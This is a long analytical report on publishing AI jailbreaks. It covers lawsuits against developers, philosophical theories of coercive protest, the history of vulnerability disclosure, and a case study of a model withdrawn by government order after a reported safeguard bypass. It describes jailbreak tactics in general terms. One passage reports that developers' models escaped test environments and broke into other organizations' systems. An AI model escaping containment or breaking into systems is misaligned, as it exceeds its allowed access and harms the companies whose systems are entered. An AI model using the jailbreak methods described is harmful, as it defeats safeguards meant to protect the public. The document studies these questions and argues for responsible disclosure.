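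Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The attorneys general also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. In these cases, a jailbreak is evidence about OpenAI's advertising as well as its product design, and the company cannot easily answer a charge of misleading parents by blaming users for misuse.

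### When the victim never used the product

OpenAI can at least argue that Adam Raine agreed to its terms, but a developer can't make that argument against someone harmed by another person's jailbreak.

A woman using the name Jane Doe filed *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action, in federal court in California on August 26, 2026. Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT's analysis of the complaint under the title *Doe v. xAI*. Doe is a survivor of child sexual abuse whose images have circulated for years, and she alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok generated new abuse images of her. She also alleges that xAI promoted sexual features and knew that users could get around Grok's limits. She argues that the company relied too heavily on filtering the words of prompts, when it should have removed the model's ability to make such images.

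xAI could blame the users who typed the prompts, but Doe's central theory is that the company itself produced, possessed and distributed illegal material. The federal laws she relies on generally punish people who act knowingly, so showing that xAI should have foreseen the abuse may not be enough. A safeguard that someone defeated could even help xAI, as evidence that it tried to prevent the images. If it knew the safeguard didn't work and kept selling the feature, the same evidence would hurt it.

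Hetzscholdt considers the claims about generating and distributing images much stronger than the claim that xAI trained Grok on existing images of Doe. The case had only just begun when Hetzscholdt's analysis appeared, and no judge had ruled on the allegations.

A new EU directive would make it harder for companies to blame a third party. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, and requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. A company that sold a defective product can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

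### Intrusions by the developers' own models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during tests. These incidents raised the question of whether developers could be liable under the CFAA, the statute companies have used against people accused of prompt injection.

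*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points to a provision on recklessly causing damage, because OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for its test. But that provision also requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and OpenAI meant to keep the models contained. No court has decided how to judge intent when a model carries out the intrusion. A hobbyist who deliberately jailbreaks a chatbot may meet the intent requirement more easily than a developer whose model breaks into another company, although the developer's model does far more damage.

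In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over such incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California business statute and seeks court orders requiring the companies to change their conduct.

### What a published jailbreak can prove

A developer will struggle to call a jailbreak unforeseeable if someone published it a year before the injury. If someone also reported it to the company, the report shows that the company knew. The complaint in *Doe v. xAI* already uses outside research this way. It cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X sued over earlier reports. The center sampled 20,000 of Grok's image posts and estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children in 11 days.

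To help a plaintiff, a published jailbreak must resemble what went wrong. A jailbreak that produces malicious software is weak evidence that a company should have expected its chatbot to encourage self-harm. One that uses a fictional story to get past a refusal is more useful, particularly if the company knew that the same tactic worked on several subjects.

A company may foresee jailbreaks without being able to prevent them. Anthropic's statement that full resistance is probably impossible shows that it expects some jailbreaks, but it also supports the argument that no company could have stopped them all. A plaintiff would do better to compare products. Two competitors withstood the FAR.AI tools that broke Grok 4.5, which is evidence that stronger safeguards were feasible.

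All this gives a developer a financial reason to discourage publication, on top of the good reason that a working method can help attackers. An outsider who reads a non-disclosure agreement can't tell which reason mattered more. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the company, because in a US lawsuit the plaintiff can demand internal documents, and a private agreement doesn't normally override a court order. But people have to suspect a problem before they can sue over it, and they can't learn of one from a secret report.

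Ignoring reports is also legally risky. A company is often liable for dangers it should have known about, and an unanswered email is damaging evidence that it was warned. A company that investigates reports promptly and records its decisions can show a jury how it responded. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document every decision about guardrails in advance, since a written risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness.

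A plaintiff can sometimes use a company's repairs as evidence too. Federal courts generally don't allow a repair made after an injury to be used to prove that the product was defective. California courts do allow it in strict liability cases, reasoning that a large manufacturer won't leave a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep the repair out of court.

In a lawsuit against a developer, both sides may want the notes of researchers who published a jailbreak. The plaintiff's lawyers will check how quickly the jailbreak worked, and the developer's lawyers will count the failed attempts.

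## Whether publishing a jailbreak is justified coercion

A researcher whose report goes unanswered can hope that a court will eventually hold the company responsible, or can promise to publish the jailbreak on a set date. A deadline gives the company a reason to act even if it thinks the researcher is wrong. Philosophers who write about protest disagree over when people may use such pressure, and security researchers were arguing about it long before chatbots existed.

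### Persuasion and pressure

The philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential account of civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* summarizes his definition as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Rawls thought it should appeal to the majority's sense of justice. He wrote that it may "warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat". Jürgen Habermas likewise thought civil disobedience should be purely symbolic, and Peter Singer described it as a way to ask the majority to think again.

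In *Domination and Disobedience*, Aitchison (2018) identifies two worries about a minority getting its way by coercion. The minority overrides a decision the majority reached by voting, and it stops treating other citizens as people who can respond to reasons. Only the second applies easily to a jailbreak aimed at a company, because no majority voted for the company's safeguards.

Some later philosophers allow limited pressure. Kimberley Brownlee thinks protesters may sometimes need it to get their issue "onto the table", and accepts it if they still try to convince people. William Smith accepts limited coercion to win publicity for a neglected view, but thinks the protesters should then step back and let ordinary debate proceed. Daniel Markovits holds that protesters may use disobedience to make a society reconsider a question, but not to impose a particular answer. By his standard, a researcher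 could threaten to publish a jailbreak to get a reply from a company, but not to get a particular fix.

Aitchison's objection to all three is that attention often changes nothing. Campaigners won the public argument for cutting fossil fuel emissions long ago, but the industry's influence over governments has kept policy from following. Reporting a jailbreak privately can also fail to bring change, as Rokach and Fire found.

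### Aitchison's conditions for coercion

Aitchison defines coercion as interfering in someone's choices to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. It takes three forms. A landowner who wants a visitor to leave can threaten a fine (deterrence), drag the visitor off the land (force), or falsely shout that the house is on fire (deceit). Deterrence makes staying less attractive but still possible, since the visitor can pay the fine. Force removes the option of staying, and deceit makes the visitor decide based on false information.

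Some threats and disruptions are too minor to be coercive. If a landowner threatens to sing in an annoying voice, the threat doesn't affect a visitor's interests enough to coerce them. Aitchison thinks a protest that blocks a road for a week is coercive, but one that blocks it for an hour is an inconvenience.

Coercion needs a justification, and Aitchison's is resistance to domination. This idea of domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no real control over how it does so. A dominating party may never need to interfere, because people adjust their behavior to avoid provoking it.

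Officials in any democracy have some power of this kind, so Aitchison sets two further conditions. The domination must be intense, meaning someone is abusing power in ways that damage the basic interests or life chances of a present or future group. It must also be entrenched, meaning inequalities of power keep reasoned argument from working.

If both conditions hold, coercion has three legitimate uses:

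- **Surrogate:** it stands in for political rights that people lack. Undocumented migrants can't vote, and a public protest could get them deported, so they and their allies may obstruct immigration raids instead.
- **Remedial:** it counteracts private interests that have too much influence over public decisions. Aitchison's example is activists who occupied land in North Dakota to stop an oil pipeline.
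- **Mobilizational:** it keeps a movement together. An illegal strike fails if enough people go to work, so strikers may denounce or exclude those who do, and may even block the entrance.

Aitchison also limits the methods. The protest must leave the political order intact, because a flawed democracy still provides goods that its collapse would destroy. The movement must not become a new source of domination, so it may make a policy harder to sustain but may not rule by fear. For example, animal rights activists might be justified in damaging laboratory equipment, but not in sending threatening letters to the scientists.

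Protesters or their allies should normally give truthful reasons for their actions, including why ordinary politics has failed. They should also answer to the people whose interests are most at stake. Aitchison does not require them to act in public or accept punishment, because doing so would often defeat the protest.

### Which parts of a jailbreak coerce anyone

Many jailbreaks depend on a false story, such as a user's claim to be a nurse, but typing one into a chatbot is not deceitful coercion in Aitchison's sense. Deceit is coercive because it manipulates someone's decision. When a chatbot accepts the nurse story, no person has decided to trust the user, and nobody at the company has even read the story. The user may have broken the terms of service, but has not yet coerced the company.

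The user can still deceive people later by cropping the prompts out of a screenshot or claiming that a minor jailbreak is universal. Aitchison tolerates lies to a bureaucracy more than lies in public debate, because the latter interfere with citizens' ability to judge for themselves.

Setting a deadline for publishing a jailbreak is deterrence, because the company can choose between fixing the flaw and accepting the bad publicity. Aitchison finds this form of coercion the easiest to justify, since it still treats the other side as able to weigh reasons.

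A researcher who publishes everything about a jailbreak on the first day can't deter the company from ignoring the report, because the company has had no chance to avoid the penalty of publication. The company may still hurry to limit the damage, and other companies may take more care, but the researcher has imposed the penalty before making any demand.

When many people use a published method, they can push a company into closing a service, as happened with the Watsonville dealership's chatbot. This was probably still deterrence, because Fullpath could have left the chatbot running and put up with the jokes. It would have been force if the messages had crashed the service. Aitchison thinks a cyberattack that shuts down a government's operations for a long time is hard to justify except in extreme cases. A car dealer's chatbot matters far less, but crashing it would also take away its owner's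 choice about whether to keep it running.

The DPD case is near the lower limit of what counts as coercion. Beauchamp made no demand, and posting a bad poem is close to annoying someone by singing, but the publicity may have given DPD a stronger reason than annoyance to switch the chatbot off. A single screenshot seldom has that effect, so most screenshots don't need to be defended as coercion.

### Whether a company is a proper target

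Aitchison writes mainly about movements that coerce a state, so the theory does not automatically cover pressure on a company. The remedial use can extend to companies, because Aitchison allows protesters to act directly against private parties, either to stop a wrong or to make them drop their opposition to reform. But the argument depends on the company's influence over public decisions. It could apply to an AI developer that lobbied against safety rules while leaving a known danger in place, but not to a furniture shop with a rude chatbot.

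Other writers accept private targets more readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists scholars who include banks, health insurers and private universities among those targets, and notes that boycotts can be coercive because they cost businesses money. After the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, Martin Luther King Jr. concluded that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them.

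The conditions about domination rule out many complaints against chatbots. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a gory scene has lost very little and can try another company's. Someone who might be killed by a chemical weapon has a basic interest at stake, may never have used a chatbot, and has no say in how the developer tests its model. If the developer knows about a flaw that could help someone make such a weapon and does nothing, it is exposing that person to a serious risk without having to answer for it.

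It is harder to show that the problem is entrenched. One unanswered email may only mean that a small team is overworked. The case is stronger if the researcher has also tried a coordinator such as CERT/CC and any public body with power over the company, and strongest if the company has used its influence to prevent such a body from existing.

Even the mobilizational use has a counterpart among jailbreakers. The threat to publish weakens if many people who find jailbreaks accept a bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement, because the company can then expect to buy silence. On Aitchison's reasoning, other researchers might be justified in publicly criticizing people who sign agreements with no end date. Harassing them would go too far, particularly since someone who has found a weapons-related jailbreak may have good reasons to keep it secret.

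### The quarrel over software flaws

The case for publishing flaws to pressure vendors is much older in software security. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier describes how vendors came to fix their products. At first researchers reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors dismissed them as "theoretical". Vendors began to fix flaws routinely only when researchers published the full details.

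Schneier argues that vendors have little financial reason to repair a flaw until publicity makes it their problem too, because the flaw mostly harms their customers. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to repair the flaw before it is made public, but he thinks this works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat.

*"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2006), a blog post replying to an earlier version of this argument, treats the threat of disclosure as even more important. It says vendors act because of what disclosure would do to their customers. If this is right, most of the benefit comes from deterrence, through threats that never have to be carried out.

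Weld Pond's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* offers some direct testimony for this. He wrote that vendors responded very differently to his own hacker group, the L0pht, which was known for publishing flaws, than to researchers who never intended to publish. Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken as little as two weeks to fix flaws the L0pht reported. This is one participant's impression, and vendors may also have responded differently because the L0pht's reports were better.

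Opponents reply that attackers read the same publications. A 2001 essay on the Information Security News mailing list credited full disclosure with improving internet security but admitted that hackers used the lists to learn about flaws and write attacks. The security expert Marcus Ranum criticized full disclosure in a column paired with Schneier's. Microsoft's *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), a company blog post, called both men at least partly wrong but agreed with Ranum that plenty of people were making the problem worse.

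### Deadlines as routine pressure

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the threat of publication a standing rule. It told vendors about a flaw and published the details after 90 days. Google (2015) defended the deadline by arguing that skilled attackers often already know about the flaws its researchers find in important targets.

The rule soon caused a dispute when Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft software in January 2015, two days before Microsoft was due to release its fix, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Project Zero later allowed up to 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready. Project Zero (2019) gave a patch due two days after the deadline as an example of the awkward timing it wanted to avoid.

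By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported within its 90-day deadline, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. The figure, which comes from Google, shows that the threat of publication rarely leads to the publication of an unfixed flaw, though it doesn't show how many flaws vendors would have fixed without a deadline.

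In July 2025 Google Project Zero added a milder form of pressure that begins earlier in the disclosure process. It said it would publicly record each report within about a week, listing the vendor, the product and the date of the report but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Even Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about this in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

Project Zero has since become stricter because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. From November 2026, the team publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists, and it has abolished the extra days. The deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

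The team is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that companies would rush to fix whatever had a deadline and neglect worse problems, or decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

A fixed rule is less arbitrary than a researcher's personal ultimatum because every vendor knows the date in advance, and the researcher can't move it to punish a company they dislike. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions if publication would probably cause very large-scale harm that a delay would help prevent. The team publicly records each exception and has made five in 12 years.

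### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

In one respect, jailbreaks suit short deadlines better than ordinary software flaws do. A software company has to get its customers to install a fix, which can take weeks, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a new classifier for everyone at once. This approach doesn't help with models that people download and run themselves.

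But the company may not be able to fix the flaw. iTnews' *Will the Project Zero bell toll for Google?* objected in 2015 that one deadline can't suit every flaw, and pointed to JASBUG, a design error in Windows that took Microsoft about a year to repair. No company knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it would be unfair to demand a complete fix within 90 days. A researcher can reasonably demand that the company reply, test the reported technique, and block it if possible.

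Publishing a weapons jailbreak also helps the public less than publishing a software flaw does. Schneier argued that people need to know about flaws to protect themselves, and someone who learns of a flaw in their email program can stop using it. But the people a weapons jailbreak endangers can't use the prompt to protect themselves. A business that runs an assistant on the model might switch it off, but it needs to know only that the jailbreak exists and what it unlocks. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, then, almost the only argument for publishing the method is that it puts pressure on the developer.

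Silvanovich rejects basing deadlines on a flaw's severity, because attackers are no less likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. This is a good reason not to give companies longer to fix severe flaws. It doesn't follow that researchers should publish severe and mild jailbreaks on the same terms, since publication may help people who would not have found the method themselves.

### Whether a pseudonymous publisher must come forward

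Rawls expected people engaged in civil disobedience to act openly and accept arrest, which would show that they respected the legal system while breaking one of its laws. But many jailbreakers publish under pseudonyms and would like to keep their accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several demands that protesters might face and that Rawls combined: acting openly, giving their names, warning the authorities in advance, and taking responsibility afterwards.

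Critics of Rawls's requirement that protesters give advance warning point out that it lets the police prevent the protest. A jailbreaker, by contrast, succeeds if the company uses the warning to fix the flaw before the deadline. A pseudonymous publisher can therefore easily meet this requirement, though many street protesters can't.

In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic defend some secret lawbreaking. Their main example is Aaron Swartz, an internet activist who hid a laptop in a wiring closet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and downloaded more than 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a paid library of academic journals. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and 11 violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, charges that carried up to 35 years in prison. He died by suicide in 2013, before trial.

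Edyvane and Kulenovic distinguish protest that tries to change people's minds from disobedience that tries to make an exclusionary practice unworkable. They argue that excluding people from basic resources, public services or public spaces can leave them citizens in name only, without the standing to be heard. Disrupters are then justified in hiding and avoiding punishment if secrecy helps to end the exclusion. Disrupters need not have tried every legal method first, because in a democracy there is always another election or petition to try.

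Swartz's plan depended on secrecy because it needed thousands of people to share articles without the publishers being able to stop them. Edyvane and Kulenovic contrast him with the Anonymous 16, hackers who flooded PayPal's website with traffic after the company cut off WikiLeaks. The attack punished PayPal without ending any exclusion, and the hackers could have held a physical sit-in or called for a boycott. Fear of a long prison sentence doesn't excuse the secrecy in either case, because Swartz and the hackers could have protested publicly with little or no penalty.

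Most pseudonymous jailbreak publishers resemble the Anonymous 16 more than Swartz. They want the public to see what they have done, and concealing their names doesn't make the jailbreak work any better. If a benefits office told its AI assistant not to explain how to appeal, claimants who quietly shared a jailbreak to get that explanation would be more like Swartz. If they announced the method, the office would block it, and other claimants would lose access to a public service.

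In *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, Delmas (2018) argues that political hacking seldom fits the idea of civil disobedience and so should not be judged by the standards of civil disobedience. Delmas instead sorts such acts into several types and judges each separately.

Guerrilla communication, which includes culture jamming, needs very little justification if it is harmless. For example, a fake Lufthansa website that advertised a "Deportation Class" with no return tickets needed only enough political or artistic value to outweigh minor downsides such as damage to the brand. The DPD poem would pass this test whether or not its author gave his name.

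Delmas sets stricter conditions for leaks of government secrets. The leak must expose serious wrongdoing or something the public ought to debate, and the leaker must try lawful routes first and take care to limit the harm. Delmas hesitates to add a condition about motive, because information can matter to the public even if the leaker acted selfishly. These conditions would naturally apply to a leaked system prompt from a public agency's chatbot.

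Delmas thinks vigilantism is rarely justified, and never when it exposes private details about individuals. After a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, Anonymous published the home address of a man it wrongly identified as the shooter, along with the school his children attended. A jailbreaker would be just as unjustified in publishing the home addresses of a company's safety staff, however negligent the company had been.

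None of these tests requires a legal name, but Rahul Sagar, a scholar cited by Edyvane and Kulenovic, argues that anonymity makes it hard for the public to see whose interests a disclosure serves. The publisher of a jailbreak might work for a competitor, as the OpenEvidence lawsuits suggest. A stable pseudonym with a record of accurate reports and a working contact address partly addresses this concern. A coordinator who knows the publisher's identity and can rule out a conflict of interest addresses it more fully.

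Users have no vote on a company's terms of service, so they have less of a duty to accept punishment from a company than from a state. Someone who publishes a jailbreak and avoids an account ban doesn't wrong anyone the way a tax evader might. Himma's stricter demand for openness makes more sense if the publication could seriously hurt someone, because the victims would then need someone to hold responsible.

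### Who chose the researcher

Unlike a movement, which has members, a jailbreaker may represent nobody. A person who alone decides when to publish a way to misuse a model has power over strangers who never agreed to it, and Aitchison warns movements against this kind of power.

Edyvane and Kulenovic defend people who resist on behalf of others, and mention white abolitionists and the white students who joined civil rights protests. The comparison helps only partly, because those protesters mainly put themselves at risk, while someone who publishes a dangerous method puts other people at risk.

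Whether the threat to publish is justified depends partly on what the researcher demands. A researcher who wants a company to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons is asking it to keep a promise it has already made, and hardly anyone the flaw endangers would object. But using the same threat to loosen the company's rules on sexual or political content imposes a contested view on its other users, and the researcher would need evidence that many of them share it. Even a popular demand doesn't entitle the researcher to risk strangers' safety, so an outside coordinator should have a say in when the jailbreak is published.

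### Who pays for the pressure

A strike costs the employer money, although customers may suffer too. A threat to publish a weapons jailbreak puts pressure on a company largely because strangers might use the jailbreak to kill bystanders, a much worse harm than the damage to the company's reputation. This makes the threat uncomfortably similar to taking hostages, even if the researcher hopes never to carry it out.

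The researcher can avoid much of this by publishing the company's failure but not the method. The announcement can say what the jailbreak unlocks, when the company received the report and whether it replied. Project Zero, a respected team, considers this kind of notice useful enough to keep a public record of recent reports.

Schneier's history suggests the company will call the flaw theoretical. To prevent that, the researcher can ask a government body such as AISI, or a trusted journalist with technical help, to confirm the result privately. This puts less pressure on the company than full disclosure, and some companies may ignore it. But if a method would give attackers substantial new help, the researcher has to accept the weaker pressure.

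The case for publishing is stronger if attackers already have the method. Project Zero publishes after seven days when it finds that someone is using a flaw against real people, because secrecy then protects the attackers. To make the same argument, a jailbreaker needs evidence that attackers are already using the jailbreak.

### Why not leave it to the law

Companies that release unsafe assistants already face lawsuits from families and state attorneys general. A public authority can also investigate, hear both sides and impose a penalty, which a researcher can't do fairly alone. A supporter of Project Zero, quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, commented on the team's 2025 change that lasting improvement would require stronger government regulation.

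Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Governments can sometimes act faster, as they did with the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but only if someone tells them about the danger. Publishing a company's failure to respond can therefore prompt legal action rather than substitute for it.

This objection still limits what researchers may do, because the case for private coercion weakens as the law improves. If a regulator accepts reports of jailbreaks and uses its power to order fixes, the problem is no longer entrenched in Aitchison's sense. A researcher in that jurisdiction should report to the regulator and give it a reasonable time to act.

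### Three publications

Three invented examples show how the conditions work together.

In the first, an insurer's chatbot has hidden instructions to discourage customers from making valid claims. A customer gets the chatbot to reveal them and complains to the insurer and the industry's ombudsman. After six months without an answer, she publishes the instructions and the prompt she used under her own name.

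In the second, a researcher finds that a leading model gives detailed help with a chemical weapon, much as Barton-Cooper found with xAI's model. The company ignores the report and two reminders. After 60 days the researcher publishes the dates and heavily redacted evidence, which a government laboratory has confirmed, but keeps the method private.

In the third, a pseudonymous user finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks and posts the full method that evening, saying companies listen only when embarrassed.

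| Condition | Insurer's instructions | Redacted weapons report | Full cyberattack method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to basic interests | Yes, if people lose money they need | Yes, many people could die | Yes, if the attacks work |
| Ordinary routes have failed | Yes | With the company, yes | The user hasn't tried any |
| The company had a chance to act | Yes | Yes | No |
| The method is safe for others to have | Yes | The researcher withholds it | No |
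| Truthful reasons | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since some companies do respond |
| Someone answers for it | The customer | The researcher, with outside confirmation | Only if people can reach the user |

The customer is justified in publishing the jailbreak, though Aitchison's theory is not the best reason. One insurer's misconduct may not distort public decisions, and some customers can switch to another company. A better reason is that the customer has hardly coerced anyone. She has told the public something true that it has a strong interest in knowing, and she would meet conditions like those Delmas sets for leaks. The prompt itself is useful mainly to people who want to check her claim.

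The weapons report is also justified, and the pressure is modest for such a serious danger. However, 60 days of silence from one company may not show that the problem is entrenched. The researcher should also have told a regulator, if one had authority over the model. Another year of silence would justify a louder campaign with more evidence of the company's neglect, but not the release of the method, which would endanger people just as much as it would now.

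The cyberattack post is not justified, and using a real name would not change that. The user punished the company before asking it for anything, and gave attackers a tool. Waiting 30 days would have made the post fairer to the company, but not to the hospitals and businesses that attackers might target.

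## What disclosed jailbreaks have led to

The disclosure with the largest known effect was a private report about Claude Fable 5 that nobody published. In June 2026, it led to a government order that took the model offline three days after its release.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* adds that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

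The first change to the safeguards was unrelated to any jailbreak. Anthropic had launched one set without telling users when they took effect. By June 11 it had apologized for this "wrong tradeoff" and promised to make them visible, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

That Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

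On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By the company's account, a 1 p.m. call gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

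The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after being unavailable to the public for about five times as long as it had been available.

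### Whether the bypass was serious

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. All eight other models that Anthropic later tested, including its weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

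Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask, and that defenders will need this kind of help from AI to keep up with attackers. Anthropic had given her the report, though, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's version on X on June 13. In the post, which is covered most fully in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks also pointed out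 that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

Anthropic compared what the technique had produced with what an attacker could already get elsewhere, while Sacks was concerned with what the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic's comparison, which is also the first step in its draft severity scale, is convincing about the results in Amazon's report. It doesn't rule out that someone could have taken the technique further, but the published accounts of Sacks's post don't mention anyone who did.

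However, Anthropic's first account, on June 12, mentioned only that the model had found vulnerabilities. On June 30 Anthropic added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Such code was the main worry, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams often write exploit code to understand a flaw before fixing it, so Anthropic could reasonably call the work defensive. But attackers can use the same code, and readers of the first statement could not have known it existed.

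Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so treating one as grounds for a recall would stop all new releases.

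That reply is a good answer to a demand that a company block all jailbreaks, but Sacks describes a demand to fix one known bypass, which Anthropic did in less than three weeks. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if its account of the deadline is right, it could comply in time only by withdrawing the model.

### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

Reporters disagree about several facts, some of which affect what kind of disclosure this was. The smallest disagreement is over when Amazon contacted officials. Most accounts say Thursday, but PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* says that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter on Friday.

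It is also unclear who started the testing. In Sacks's version, the partner came forward with the jailbreak. Nolan reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was acting more like a consultant than an outsider with a warning.

CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies that called may have had their own findings or only been worried about Amazon's.

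The most important disagreement is about China. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes the order to a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Semafor reported a suspicion that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. No public evidence shows that a hostile group was using the method. Such evidence would make the order much easier to defend, even if the group gained little from the method.

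### What the fix cost

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique still gets past the new classifier in less than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that testers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

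The fix probably did little to stop attackers. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could write the same attack code. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests too, but an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got could have used several other models from the start.

The fix caused more false alarms for programmers, though Anthropic has not said how many more. A later change to a different filter gives some idea of how much strict settings can catch. On August 7 the company loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists lab results and symptoms among the everyday subjects that would now get through more often. The biology figure can't be applied to the cybersecurity filter,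 but it suggests that many of the questions diverted to keep out a few dangerous ones had been ordinary medical questions.

Users have also given up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The company admits that this has hurt its standing with customers. The policy predates Amazon's report.

The shutdown affected far more people than the new filter did. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, these users lost more from the government's response than they were likely to lose from the jailbreak.

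The report also led Anthropic to promise designated government agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to say it would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. The company also began setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These changes could matter more than the classifier because they also apply to future jailbreaks.

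### Who could apply the pressure

Amazon didn't need publicity because it could reach senior officials directly, and they had the legal power to stop Anthropic from serving much of its market. Barton-Cooper had warned xAI about a graver danger, a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Who reported the problem affected the response more than what they had found.

This makes the case weak support for jailbreaking as protest. Aitchison defends coercion for people whom ordinary politics has failed, and Amazon is not in that position because it has access to the White House. The case better supports private reporting, because Amazon got a fix without making the method public. But Anthropic acted only after the government intervened, so the case doesn't show that a private report alone would have worked.

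The dispute was also hard to judge from outside because each side described a report that the public could not read, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government. Amazon's motives were unclear too. Its large financial interest in Anthropic's success makes a malicious report less likely, but Axios found it puzzling that an investor would do the company such harm. A severity rating from an independent laboratory would have helped outsiders judge the dispute without revealing the method.

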